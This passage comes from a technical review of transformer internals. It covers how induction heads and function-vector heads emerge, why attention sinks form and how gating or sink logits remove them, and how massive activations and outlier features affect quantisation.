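The experiments with designed data suggest that repetition in the context is what matters. Repetition can be varied in real text too. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained two-layer models of 50 million parameters on a billion tokens of web text. No induction heads formed when the model saw 16 tokens or fewer at a time, or when only 30 per cent of the passages contained a repeated pair of tokens. With artificial data, pairs that recurred often and reliably were enough to produce induction heads. The overall frequency distribution, which mattered so much in Chan and colleagues' experiments, made a difference only in borderline cases.

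Aoyama and colleagues also found a formula for the training step at which induction heads begin to form. With $B$ sequences per step and $C$ tokens per sequence,

$$U=\frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}.$$

The formula does not include model size. Across models of 50 million to 7 billion parameters, its predicted times correlated with the observed times at 0.986. For Pythia, which trained on 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens per step, the formula gives about step 390, or 0.8 billion tokens.

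The formula works less well for the models of Olsson and colleagues. With 128 sequences of 8,192 tokens per step, it predicts that the change starts at about 0.4 billion tokens, but their small models changed between 1 and 3 billion. They raised the learning rate gradually over the first 1.5 billion tokens, which may have delayed the change, or the formula may not extend to such long sequences. Still, if model size doesn't affect when the circuit forms, researchers can use a 50-million-parameter model to study what does affect the timing.

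### Few-shot learning in larger models

It is much less clear that small models show what the circuit is for. Few-shot learning, in which the model infers a task from examples in its prompt, often requires an answer that is not in the prompt. For example, "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Peru:" contains no "Lima" to copy. In 2023, two groups found that the output of certain heads contains a compact representation of the task, such as "give the capital". Adding this *function vector* to the residual stream can make a model perform the task without examples.

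In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared these function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters, including Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2. To identify function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in the examples so that the prompt no longer showed the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on intact prompts, and measured how much this raised the probability of the right answer. They classed the 2 per cent of heads with the largest effect as function-vector heads, and the 2 per cent that scored highest for induction behaviour on repeated random tokens as induction heads.

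The top induction heads and the top function-vector heads had no heads in common in seven models, and overlapped by 5 to 15 per cent in the rest. But heads in each group also scored quite high on the measure for the other, which complicates ablation. When Yin and Steinhardt switched off the top induction heads, few-shot accuracy fell. When they spared any that were also top function-vector heads, accuracy in models above a billion parameters fell no more than when they switched off random heads. Switching off function-vector heads that were not strong induction heads still reduced accuracy substantially, especially in larger models. In the 70-million-parameter model, the two kinds mattered about equally.

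They also measured the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, as Olsson and colleagues had done. By this measure, switching off induction heads did more harm than switching off function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, though the gap narrowed as models grew. Induction heads help larger models predict later tokens in a long text, but this is a different ability from learning a task from ten examples, so the two studies conflict less than they seem to. Olsson and colleagues knew of both meanings of in-context learning and chose the one that didn't depend on particular tasks.

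Ablating induction heads in a trained model may understate their contribution, because other parts of a network sometimes compensate when one is switched off. Induction heads may also matter more during training than afterwards. In the Pythia models, few-shot accuracy started to rise at about the time induction heads formed, while function-vector heads became noticeable only around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had started out as induction heads, but none changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt suspect that induction, the simpler mechanism, helps the model learn the more complex function-vector mechanism. One could test this by suppressing induction heads during training and checking whether function-vector heads still develop, but they did not run that experiment.

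*What Survives the Reset* (November 2026) provides further evidence that induction heads matter early in training. It examines models that receive a short round of training on natural language before their main pretraining. After 10 million words of pretraining, their perplexity is 45 per cent lower than that of models that began with random weights, but after 300 million words it is only 1 per cent lower. Copying just the induction circuit and the components that feed it into a randomly initialised model recovered about 80 per cent of the benefit at 30 million words. The circuit evidently helps a great deal early in training, and models without the extra training soon learn it. But the experiment measured ordinary prediction and not few-shot learning, so Yin and Steinhardt's suggestion remains untested.

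Both kinds of head may have a common origin in the data. Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych (2026), in *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale*, argue that text has hidden structure on several levels, such as the topic of a document and the subject of each passage within it. To predict well, a model has to combine clues from separate passages, and they prove that under certain assumptions this requires matching and summarising information across the context. They trained one model on sequences from an artificial grammar with such levels and another on sequences in which each token depends only on the few before it. Induction heads and function vectors developed in the first model, as they do in OLMo-1B, but not in the second.

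Induction heads can also form without levels. They form on the symbol sequences of Edelman and colleagues, which have no levels within a sequence, because the probabilities keep changing. If the probabilities stayed the same throughout training, a model could store them in its weights, and attending to earlier symbols would help little. Levels may matter more for function vectors, which have to represent a task shared by several examples. Rohweder and colleagues compared their artificial data with a language model trained on natural text, but testing the explanation there would require removing the hidden structure from natural text and training again.

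## Attention sinks

When Xiao and colleagues dropped the opening tokens of a long text from Llama 2's memory, the model's predictions collapsed. Keeping four of those tokens prevented this, which solved their engineering problem but did not explain why a trained model directs so much attention to tokens whose content hardly matters, or why those tokens are almost always at the start. Most of the answers have come from studying much smaller networks.

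### Counting sinks

For a text of $T$ tokens, Gu and colleagues average the attention that a head gives to the first token:

$$\bar a_1=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}a_{i1}.$$

They measure sinks by the percentage of a model's heads for which $\bar a_1$ exceeds 0.3, calculated on 100 texts of 64 tokens. At that length, a head that spread its attention evenly over the available tokens would have an $\bar a_1$ of only about 0.07. Longer texts give lower scores, so comparisons have to use texts of the same length.

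By this measure, about 99 per cent of the heads in Llama 3 8B have a sink, compared with 18.18 per cent in the standard 60-million-parameter model that Gu and colleagues trained. The small model's shorter training probably accounts for part of the difference. In *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) found sinks in 36 per cent of the heads of a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens, and in 77 per cent when they trained the same design on 100 billion.

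### Training ablations

Attention sinks still formed after most changes to the architecture. Between 18 and 36 per cent of heads had a sink across five ways of encoding word order, and 20 per cent had one in a model with no such encoding. Sinks also formed when the number of heads, the nonlinear function in the feed-forward layers or the position of the normalisation step was changed.

The sink depends on successful training. In the standard model it appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000, and lower learning rates delayed and weakened it. When Gu and colleagues trained for the same number of steps on far less text, it disappeared. Weight decay raised the share of heads with a sink from 15% without it to 41% at a strength of 0.5, but at a strength of 5 the share fell to almost zero and the model hardly learned anything.

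Changing the training data could move the sink to another token. When a random token replaced the first token of every sequence, the sink stayed in first place and even grew slightly, to 27 per cent of heads. When random tokens replaced the first two, it moved to the second. It also moved when every sequence had the same fixed token in second or third place. Changing the loss could move the sink too. A language model normally never has to predict the first token, because nothing comes before it. When Gu and colleagues exempted the first five tokens from prediction, the sink formed on one of those five, but not always the first. Training seems to place the sink on a token that the model can easily recognise and can spare for a purpose other than its meaning.

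Gu and colleagues then gave each head an extra learned key that belonged to no token and fixed its value vector at zero, so that a head could attend to it without adding anything to the residual stream. After this change, 73 per cent of heads had a sink on the extra key and none had one on the first token, while the loss was practically unchanged. Adding an extra value vector without a key did not move the sink. When they fixed the extra key's value at a long vector instead of zero, the sink returned to the first token, presumably because attending to the extra key now disturbed the output. These results suggest that heads need a position that can absorb unneeded attention.

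Attention heads would not need a sink if their attention weights did not have to add up to one. To test this, Gu and colleagues replaced the exponential function in the softmax with a sigmoid, which turns each score separately into a number between 0 and 1. They trained one model that used these numbers directly and another that divided them by their sum. A third model used a different positive function, ELU plus one, also without dividing by the sum.

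| Function applied to the scores | Weights add up to one | Heads with a sink | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential (softmax) | Yes | 18.18% | 3.73 |
| Sigmoid | No | 0.44% | 3.70 |
| Sigmoid | Yes | 30.24% | 3.74 |
| ELU plus one | No | 0.80% | 3.69 |

The two sigmoid models differ only in the division, so comparing them isolates the effect of requiring the weights to add up to one. (Softmax without division was not an option, because the exponentials grow too large.) The measure is slightly indirect for the models without division, because their weights are not shares of a total, and Gu and colleagues converted them into shares after training to count sinks.

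The result held at 1 billion parameters, where switching from softmax to the undivided sigmoid reduced the share of heads with a sink from 45.11% to 2.46%. The loss rose slightly, from 3.07 to 3.10. Gu and colleagues conclude that sinks arise at least partly because a head cannot lower its attention to one token without raising it elsewhere. They also found no sinks in some models whose attention weights could be negative, which also loosens this dependence.

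### How a model recognises the first token

If sinks form without any encoding of word order, the model must have another way of telling which token is first. Peng and colleagues trace it to the rule that tokens can attend only to themselves and to earlier tokens. The first token therefore attends only to itself, and a head's output there is simply that token's own value vector. At later positions the output is an average of several value vectors, and averaging vectors that point in different directions gives a shorter one. If the value vectors have length 1 and an average inner product of $\rho$ with each other, the expected squared length of the output at position $i$ is

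$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert o_i\rVert^2=\rho+(1-\rho)\,\mathbb{E}\sum_{j\le i}a_{ij}^2 .$$

The sum is 1 for the first token and smaller wherever a head spreads its attention. In the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the average length of the attention output falls from 0.87 at the first token to 0.59 at the token 64 positions later. The feed-forward parts of the first two layers amplify this difference into the very long, nearly constant vector that later heads single out.

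This explains why Gu and colleagues found sinks in 91 per cent of Llama 3 8B's heads on a sequence of random tokens, but in none on a single token repeated. When every token is the same, attention averages identical vectors, which leaves them unchanged, so the first token is indistinguishable from the rest. GPT-2 XL still has sinks in 62 per cent of its heads on repeated tokens because it adds a learned vector for each position to its input.

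Sinks in Llama 3.1 8B mostly do not depend on the special marker that Llama models normally put at the start of every text. When Peng and colleagues removed the marker, sinks became rarer in the first two layers, but from the third layer on the percentage of heads with a sink hardly changed (95.39 to 95.35). In Mistral 7B, removing the marker reduced the percentage from 87 to 2. Peng and colleagues attribute this to Mistral's sliding window, which lets each layer attend only to recent tokens, so tokens further into the text cannot attend directly to the first one. Mistral's sinks appear to depend on the marker itself, so an explanation found in Llama would have been wrong for Mistral.

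Peng and colleagues report that when Li and colleagues (2026) prevented a token in the middle of a text from attending to anything before it, that token became a sink.

### A toy task in which the head is often idle

In ordinary text it is hard to tell when a head has nothing useful to do. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai and colleagues, 2024) introduces a task, Bigram-Backcopy, in which this is known in advance. Each sequence begins with a start marker, followed by characters from a set of 64. Usually the next character depends only on the current one, with probabilities taken from Shakespeare's text. But after any of three trigger characters ("t", "e" and the space), the next character repeats the one before the trigger, so "a" followed by "t" is always followed by another "a".

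A transformer with one layer and one attention head learned the task almost perfectly. Its feed-forward part made the predictions at ordinary characters, which need no information from earlier positions. At a trigger, the head attended to the previous character and copied it. At other characters, it attended mostly to the start marker, whose value vector had become very small. Switching off the head made copying worse than random guessing but did not affect the ordinary predictions. Guo and colleagues call such a head active on triggers and dormant elsewhere.

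By step 1,000 the model had learned both parts of the task, but attention to the start marker kept growing and its value vector kept shrinking. To find out why, Guo and colleagues reduced the model to a few quantities. Let $\alpha$ be the head's score for the start marker when the current character $v$ is not a trigger, with all other scores at zero, and let $\beta$ be the marker's value vector. The sequence so far contains $M$ characters, $M_k$ of which are character $k$. The model's logits are then

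$$\log p_v+\frac{e^{\alpha}}{e^{\alpha}+M}\,\beta+\frac{1}{e^{\alpha}+M}\sum_k M_k\,\xi_k\,u_k ,$$

where $\xi_k u_k$ is the value vector of character $k$ and raises only the logit of that character.

The first term comes from the feed-forward part and is already correct. The last term raises the logits of the characters that have appeared, which makes the prediction worse. The value vectors can't shrink to zero, because the head needs them for copying. Training therefore increases $\alpha$, which makes the last term smaller but gives more weight to $\beta$. If $\beta$ favours some characters over others, it distorts the prediction, so training evens it out. Once $\beta$ is even, it adds the same number to every logit, which doesn't change the probabilities. Attending to the start marker then does no harm, and training can increase $\alpha$ further. Guo and colleagues call this *mutual reinforcement*.

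The growth slows down over time. When $\alpha$ is large, the unwanted term is proportional to $e^{-\alpha}$, and the excess loss to its square. This gives

$$\frac{d\alpha}{dt}\propto e^{-2\alpha},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \alpha(t)\approx\tfrac12\log t .$$

The proof has a gap because it analyzes how $\alpha$ grows with $\beta$ held fixed and how $\beta$ evens out with $\alpha$ held fixed. When both can change, solutions without a strong sink are also possible, because $\beta$ can cancel the unwanted term exactly. The trained models ended up with large $\alpha$, but the theory doesn't show that they had to.

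If this account is right, nothing should drive up the start marker's score when a head can set all its weights to zero. Guo and colleagues replaced the softmax with a ReLU, which sets negative scores to zero and does not make the weights add up to one. The model learned the task within 200 steps and developed no sink.

Rizwan and colleagues varied how often a model has to produce something useful. Their eight-layer models, with about one million parameters, had to find a value hidden among filler and state it at the end. When the models were trained to predict every token, the first token received 31.6 per cent of the attention on average. When they were trained only on the final answer, it received 4.9 per cent. The models answered about a third of the questions correctly either way. This fits the idea that sinks come from positions where a head must produce an output but has nothing to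 contribute. However, each kind of training was run only three times, and the first token's share ranged from 9 to 46 per cent across the three runs trained on every token.

### Checks in Llama 2 and OLMo

Guo and colleagues looked for heads in Llama 2 7B that switch between active and dormant. They found one in the middle of the network that attends mostly to the first token on Wikipedia articles and to many different tokens on computer code from GitHub. Removing its output made predictions clearly worse on code and hardly affected them on Wikipedia. They chose this head because its behaviour is easy to interpret, and they say other heads depend on context in subtler ways. This head is a good example of the mechanism, but we can't infer from it how many of Llama 2's sinks work this way.

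Guo and colleagues tested the predictions about training on OLMo 7B, because Meta has not released training checkpoints for Llama 2. They examined one layer on the text "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." at checkpoints up to step 449,000. Both the first token and the full stop became sinks. Their combined share of attention rose quickly to over 90 per cent and stayed there, and their value vectors shrank between about steps 10,000 and 100,000, as in the toy task. The toy model also gave a new prediction, that a sink's score would end up nearly the same whatever the current token was. This held when they added 128 random tokens to the text, one at a time.

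The paper classed the predicted logarithmic growth of the sink's score as inconclusive in OLMo, although the score rose roughly logarithmically between steps 10,000 and 100,000. The prediction assumes plain gradient descent in infinitely small steps. Even in the toy transformer, which was trained with the common optimiser Adam, growth was nearly logarithmic only from step 1,000 to 10,000. The curve then steepened before levelling off at around step 100,000. The toy task thus predicted the direction of the changes in a large model better than their speed.

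### Whether a softmax model needs a sink

Guo and colleagues explain how training can lead to a sink. In *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, Ran-Milo (2026) asks whether a softmax model could work without one, however it is trained. The proof uses a task much like Bigram-Backcopy. Each sequence has a start marker and one trigger token. The model must output zero everywhere except at the trigger, where it must output the average of the token vectors since the marker, including the trigger's own.

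For a single attention layer, Ran-Milo proves that if the largest possible error is small enough, attention to the start marker must be arbitrarily close to 1 at every position except the trigger, on almost all sequences. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose a head gives a noticeable share of its attention to an ordinary token at a position where the output has to be zero. The value vector of that token must then be close to zero.
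2. If this happens often enough, there are two clearly different tokens whose value vectors are both close to zero.
3. Put each of them in front of a trigger. The correct averages differ, but the model's outputs are almost the same, because neither token contributes anything.

The start marker avoids this problem because it isn't included in the average, so its value vector can be zero. With ReLU attention, the same task has an exact solution that gives the marker no attention. The proof also extends to other kinds of attention if the weights always add up to at least some fixed positive amount and adding a token never increases another token's weight. The sigmoid with division meets both conditions, and Gu and colleagues found many sinks with it.

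The theorem's assumptions are restrictive. Each token's vector indicates whether the token is the marker, the trigger or an ordinary token, the content is random and continuous, and the model has only attention layers, without feed-forward parts or a residual stream. In a full transformer, another component could in principle cancel an unwanted output. The theorem is also weaker for models with several layers, where it guarantees only that a sink forms at some position in some layer. When Ran-Milo trained models with a residual stream and four layers of four heads each, some heads developed sinks and at least one did not.

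Barbero and colleagues (2025) argue that sinks serve a purpose and are not just a by-product of the softmax. According to Ran-Milo, they see the sink as a way to control how much information passes between tokens. A head that attends to several tokens mixes their vectors, and too much mixing over many layers could make the tokens hard to tell apart. A head can avoid this by attending to a token with a very small value vector. One of their examples is a head in Google's Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the start marker.

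This is compatible with the results on normalisation. Barbero and colleagues explain why it helps a head to do nothing, and Gu and colleagues explain why a head in a softmax model does nothing by forming a sink. If both are right, suppressing sinks should harm the model unless heads get another way to do nothing. Ran-Milo likewise expects penalising attention to the first token to weaken the model or make the sink reappear elsewhere.

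### Giving large models another way to do nothing

The gate that Qiu and colleagues added to their 15-billion-parameter models is such an alternative. It multiplies each entry of a head's output by a number between 0 and 1:

$$o_i'=o_i\odot\sigma(Wx_i),$$

where $x_i$ is the normalised residual stream at the current token, $W$ is a learned matrix and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. A head can now attend to anything and still contribute nothing. After training, the average value of the gate was 0.116, so it was nearly closed most of the time.

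Qiu and colleagues also tried other versions, which makes their test much more informative than a single comparison. They measure the sink as the average share of attention on the first token, so their figure can't be compared directly with the percentage of heads that Gu and colleagues report.

| Gate | Attention on the first token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 6.026 |
| On each entry of each head's output | 4.8% | 5.761 |
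| One number for each head's output | 7.3% | 5.792 |
| On the output, but shared by all heads | 30.1% | 5.801 |
| On the value vectors | 29.7% | 5.820 |
| On the output, but the same for every text | 36.4% | 5.917 |
| On the output, but never below 0.5 | 45.1% | 5.900 |

The sink almost disappears only if the gate can close, is separate for each head and depends on the current token. This is what one would expect if heads use sinks to output almost nothing. A gate on the value vectors depends on the token being read, so a head can't use it to shut off its output at one position and still read the same token from another. This gate still removed most of the massive activations, so sinks and massive activations don't always occur together.

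Most of the improvement in perplexity must come from something other than removing the sink. The gate on the value vectors achieves 78 per cent of the best gate's improvement while leaving much of the sink in place, and even the gate that can't close helps. Qiu and colleagues point to the nonlinear step that a gate adds between two matrix multiplications. Extra parameters alone explain little of the improvement, because adding the same number as more heads reduced perplexity only to 5.953.

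The gate made the clearest practical difference on long texts. Qiu and colleagues trained models for texts of 32,000 tokens, and models with and without the gate scored almost equally on a retrieval benchmark at that length. They then extended the models to 128,000 tokens by rescaling the encoding of word order, without further training. At the new length, the ordinary model scored 31.65 and the gated one 58.82. They suspect that a model's sinks adapt poorly to the rescaling, but they have not shown this.

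OpenAI's gpt-oss models use a simpler remedy, a learned number $b$ for each head in the denominator of the softmax:

$$a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\exp(b)+\sum_{m\le i}\exp(s_{im})},$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the match between query and key. This *sink logit* works like the extra key with a value of zero that Gu and colleagues had tried, except that its score is the same for every query. Wang (2026), in *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, measured where attention goes in the smaller model, gpt-oss-20b. In the 12 layers that use a sliding window, the extra term takes 48 per cent of the attention and the first token 0.3 per cent. In the 12 layers with full attention, the extra term takes 34 per cent. Six of these layers still give the first token between 9 and 17 per cent, but its value vector there is at least as long as those of other tokens. Wang concludes that the heads are reading it as content.

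No public version of gpt-oss lacks the sink logit, so we can't tell from these measurements alone what the sink logit changed. Wang compared small models with and without one. At 124 million parameters, adding a sink logit lowered the share of attention on the first token from 6.0 to 0.5 per cent, and the first token's value vector returned to normal length. A gate on the value vectors left 7.1 per cent of attention on the first token, consistent with Qiu and colleagues' result at 15 billion parameters.

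In Wang's models the extra term took 12 per cent of the attention at 10 million parameters and 54 per cent at 350 million. Yet the improvement in loss shrank from 0.0185 at 10 million to 0.0052 at 124 million. Wang suggests that larger models form better sinks of their own and so gain less from a built-in one. Three runs at 350 million parameters gave improvements of 0.0013, 0.0271 and 0.0026, which are too noisy to confirm the trend.

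Rizwan and colleagues can explain why gating had no clear effect on the sink in their much smaller models. After only 1,500 training steps, the gate's average value was 0.686, so it was still open most of the time, and the heads had not learned to use it. We can conclude little from this about gating in models that train for longer.

Peng and colleagues instead made the sink stronger. They reserved a few channels of the residual stream for the first token and set those channels to zero for all other tokens, which makes the first token easy to recognise from the start of training. They compared this with gating in 1-billion-parameter models trained on 20 billion tokens. At the lowest of three learning rates, 54% of heads had a sink in the ordinary model, 71% with the reserved channels and 0.5% with gating. Average scores on five benchmarks were 52.3 for the ordinary model and 54.6 for both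 methods. The two methods also scored about the same at the other learning rates.

Peng and colleagues' results don't fully support their conclusion that models benefit from forming a sink early. The gated models did just as well with almost no sinks, and among the three ordinary models, the one with the fewest sinks had the highest score, although its learning rate was also different. The gate and the reserved channels may both help because they give heads a reliable way to do nothing early in training. One could test this by adding the reserved channels to a model that already has a gate. If this explanation is right, they should make little difference there.

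## Massive activations and outlier features

In models like Llama 2, the tokens that are attention sinks usually also have *massive activations*, extremely large values in a few channels of the residual stream. Researchers often confuse these with *outlier features*, channels that have unusually large values at many tokens. Both involve only a few channels, and both make it harder to compress a model by storing its numbers less precisely. But massive activations are far larger, and the two occur at different tokens.

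Sun and colleagues described massive activations systematically in 2024. According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, a paper from New York University, they found these activations almost exclusively at the first token and at delimiters such as full stops and line breaks. Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues defined outlier features in *LLM.int8()* (2022). A channel counts as an outlier feature if it reaches a magnitude of at least 6 in at least 25 per cent of the layers and at 6 per cent or more of the tokens. In a text of 2,048 tokens, 6 per cent is 123 tokens, so a channel with huge values only at the first token and a few full stops would not count. One model with 6.7 billion parameters had about 150,000 outlier values in a text of that length, all in the same six channels.

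Even specialists confuse massive activations with outlier features. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* credits Dettmers and colleagues with first identifying massive activations, although they described outlier features. Chavan, Lele and colleagues (2026), in *S2D*, write that outliers can be 150,000 times as large as ordinary values, but that figure is the number of outlier values in one text.

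### How a massive activation forms

In Llama 2 7B, the first token's vector has an ordinary length until the second of 32 layers, where the feed-forward part adds enormous values to a few channels. Later layers add values 100 to 1,000 times smaller to those channels, so the residual stream carries the massive activation almost unchanged until layer 31. There, the feed-forward part adds about the same values with the opposite sign, which cancels the massive activation shortly before the model computes its prediction. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* reports the same rise, plateau and fall in other Llama and Qwen models.

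The feed-forward part of these models has two input matrices instead of one. It multiplies the normalised vector $x$ by both, applies a function called SiLU to one of the results, and multiplies the two results entry by entry:

$$F(x)=W_{\text{down}}\bigl(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x)\odot W_{\text{up}}\,x\bigr),\qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z)=\frac{z}{1+e^{-z}} .$$

For large positive $z$, SiLU returns almost exactly $z$. The tokens that develop massive activations are in this range, so for them the function has hardly any effect. Each output channel $k$ is then a sum of products of two linear functions of $x$, which makes it a quadratic function:

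$$F(x)_k\approx\sum_i w_{ki}\,(g_i\cdot x)(u_i\cdot x)=x^{\top}S_k\,x .$$

Here $g_i$ and $u_i$ are the $i$-th rows of $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$, $w_{ki}$ is an entry of $W_{\text{down}}$, and $S_k$ is a symmetric matrix that combines all these weights. In the channels with massive activations, some of the $w_{ki}$ are unusually large, and the matching $g_i$ and $u_i$ point in nearly the same direction. One eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ of $S_k$ is then far larger than the rest. If $s$ is the unit vector that belongs to it,

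$$F(x)_k\approx\lambda_k\,(s\cdot x)^2=\lambda_k\,d\cos^2\theta ,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $x$ and $s$, and $d$ is the number of channels. (The normalised vector has length $\sqrt d$.) For a vector in a random direction, $\cos^2\theta$ is $1/d$ on average, and the output is about $\lambda_k$. A vector that points exactly along $s$ produces $d$ times as much, which is 4,096 times in Llama 2 7B.

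All the affected channels have nearly the same $s$, so they become huge together, in nearly fixed proportions, and only at the few tokens whose vectors point along $s$.

The first token attends only to itself, so an attention layer just multiplies that token's normalised vector by a fixed matrix. Training can shape this matrix to turn the vector towards $s$. The New York group tried every token in Llama 2 7B's vocabulary in first position, and 31,887 of the 32,000 produced a massive activation. The exceptions were mainly rare characters whose vectors had hardly changed during training. Full stops and line breaks attend mostly to themselves in the early layers, so their vectors end up pointing along $s$ too.

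Normalisation then limits every entry to $\sqrt d$, which is 64 in this model, and makes the vectors for the first token and a full stop almost identical. Their keys vary along only one or two of a head's 128 dimensions. A head has an attention sink if its queries lie closer to this nearly constant key than to the keys of ordinary tokens.

### Sinks without massive activations

This mechanism seems to imply that a model needs massive activations to form sinks. The New York group tested this by training about forty Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters from scratch, changing one setting at a time. The paper reports 100 billion training tokens per model, but its listed settings of 5,000 steps with 2 million tokens each give 10 billion. If the lower figure is right, one run took about 4 × 10²⁰ calculations, and all forty together took slightly less than training Pythia-12B once. Training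 ablations at this size are therefore practical when an effect appears early in training.

The sink ratio below is the percentage of attention heads that have a sink. It follows Gu and colleagues' measure, except that any token in the first half of the text can be the sink.

| Normalisation | Largest activation | Sink ratio | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before each attention and feed-forward part (standard) | 3,818 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
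| Before and after each part ("sandwich") | 520 | 44.7% | 9.8 |
| Sandwich, with queries and keys normalised instead of the attention part's input | 92 | 42.0% | 10.0 |
| DynamicTanh, which squashes each entry separately | 153 | 61.0% | 10.0 |

A second normalisation step limits how much each part can add to the residual stream. DynamicTanh acts on each entry separately, so a very large entry no longer shrinks the others. These changes cut the largest activation by 86 to 98 per cent without worsening perplexity, but the attention sinks remained. The model with DynamicTanh still singled out the first token, though the paper does not explain how.

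Massive activations can also occur with few sinks. When the group trained a model to predict only tokens after the first 1,024, its largest activation rose to 38,470 and its sink ratio fell to 13 per cent. They conclude that sinks mainly help heads ignore distant text when a prediction depends on the last few words. However, they measured the sink ratio on 64-token texts, and this model had never been trained to predict tokens that early, which may partly explain the fall. Switching off weight decay is a clearer example. It more than tripled the largest activation, to 12,275, and lowered the sink ratio to 33.8 per cent.

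The group also replaced the feed-forward part, and large activations still appeared. The largest was 3,369 with an older design that has a single input matrix, 688 with just one linear layer, and 637 with extra attention layers in place of all feed-forward parts. In the last two cases the values built up gradually over several layers. The quadratic amplifier therefore explains how Llama produces a massive activation in one step, but it can't be the reason training produces them. The paper suggests that the nearly constant vector gives the attention heads something like an extra set of fixed parameters. This fits the low value of 92 in the model that normalises queries and keys directly. The paper gives one result per setting, so small differences in sink ratio may be due to chance, but the differences in the largest activation are far too big for that.

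The sink ratio rose sharply with the size of the heads. With 32 heads, lengthening each head's queries and keys from 8 to 128 entries raised the ratio from 4.1 to 46.0 per cent. The longer heads also raised the total capacity of attention and improved the model, so the group ran a second comparison that kept the number of heads times their length at 4,096. The ratio still rose, from 11.0 per cent with 512 heads of length 8 to 41.1 per cent with 128 heads of length 32 and 52.1 per cent with 16 heads of length 256. They attribute this to longer keys leaving more room to separate the sink's key from all the others.

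Gu and colleagues had found that at 60 million parameters, sinks formed whatever the number of heads. This is compatible with the results at 7 billion parameters, where the number of heads also mattered little. Increasing it from 8 to 32, with heads of length 128, raised the sink ratio only from 37.1 to 46.0 per cent. Head length mattered mostly below 32 entries, and models normally have longer heads. Gu and colleagues were also asking whether sinks form at all, and in the larger model a few formed even with heads of length 8. Training a 60-million-parameter model with heads this short would show whether the effect of length depends on model size.

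### The single-layer account

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, identify the layer where the massive activation appears in each of ten models, such as layer 2 in Mistral 7B, layer 4 in Qwen2.5 7B and layer 7 in Qwen3 8B. They also find that in layer 7 of Qwen3-4B, the first token's vector is concentrated in channels where the learned constants of the normalisation step are large, so it enters the feed-forward part already longer than the other tokens' vectors.

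When Shi and colleagues removed this normalisation step from the finished model, the massive activation became much smaller but did not disappear. When they removed the layer's feed-forward part, large values still appeared in the middle of the network and then faded. Other layers must therefore contribute too. The New York group found that in Qwen2.5 7B, the feed-forward parts of the fourth and fifth layers add the giant values.

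Shi and colleagues conclude that massive activations, not the softmax, cause sinks. They found that strong sinks appear in the layer right after the massive activation, and that masking some channels of the first token's vector weakens them. This reasonably explains how a trained Qwen3 model produces its sinks, but it does not show what sinks require, because the models with changed normalisation formed sinks without massive activations, and Gu and colleagues had nearly eliminated sinks by changing the softmax.

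The masking is also meant to make attention more flexible, on the theory that a vector that never changes limits it. It raised the average score of a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on five benchmarks from 64.43 to 64.91. In Llama 3.1 8B, the same masking without retraining slightly lowered all five reported scores.

### The threshold at 6.7 billion parameters

Dettmers and colleagues came across outlier features because a standard method of compression stopped working in larger models. The method, quantisation, replaces each number with a whole number from −127 to 127:

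$$x_{\text{int}}=\mathrm{round}\left(\frac{127\,x}{\max|x|}\right).$$

A single large value makes 8-bit rounding less precise for all the others. If the maximum is 60, the rounded values are 0.47 apart, and everything between −0.23 and 0.23 becomes zero. With one scale for a whole matrix, 8-bit rounding raised the perplexity of a 2.7-billion-parameter model only from 14.43 to 15.11. At 13 billion parameters, perplexity rose from 12.45 to 19.08, which made the compressed large model worse than the compressed smaller one. Dettmers and colleagues kept the few outlier channels in 16 bits and rounded the rest, which brought perplexity back to 12.45.

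A finished model depends heavily on these channels. There were at most seven, but setting them to zero raised perplexity by 600 to 1,000 per cent. Removing seven random channels raised it by 0.1 per cent.

The paper is best known for reporting a sudden jump in outlier features. Between 6 and 6.7 billion parameters, the share of layers with these features rose from 65 to 100 per cent, and the share of tokens affected rose from 35 to 75 per cent. When Dettmers and colleagues arranged the same models by perplexity instead of size, the jump disappeared, and outliers spread smoothly as models got better at prediction. They therefore suggested that researchers could predict the effect by studying smaller models, which the sudden jump had seemed to rule out.

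The jump also rests on comparing different kinds of model. The paper examined four GPT-2 models, five models from Meta, and GPT-J from EleutherAI. GPT-J is the only one with 6 billion parameters, and the one with 6.7 billion is Meta's. The two were trained by different organisations using different software, so the difference between them could have many causes besides the extra 700 million parameters. Model suites such as Pythia were later built to avoid this problem.

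The damage from rounding also did not grow steadily with model size. The crudest method did the most damage to Meta's smallest model, which has 125 million parameters, raising its perplexity from 25.65 to 87.76. Dettmers and colleagues also chose the thresholds in their definition of an outlier feature so that this model would have exactly one, and different thresholds would have changed the number found in small models.

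### The training recipe

Simple 8-bit rounding badly damages Meta's OPT-175B but does little harm to BLOOM-176B, which is almost the same size. This suggests that size alone does not cause the outlier features that make models hard to compress. In *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale*, Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues (2023) looked for the cause in the training recipe. They first varied the recipe in models with 410 million parameters, but rounding harmed these models too little to compare recipes. They then moved up to 6 billion parameters, where each run of 75,000 steps took about three days on 128 TPU cores.

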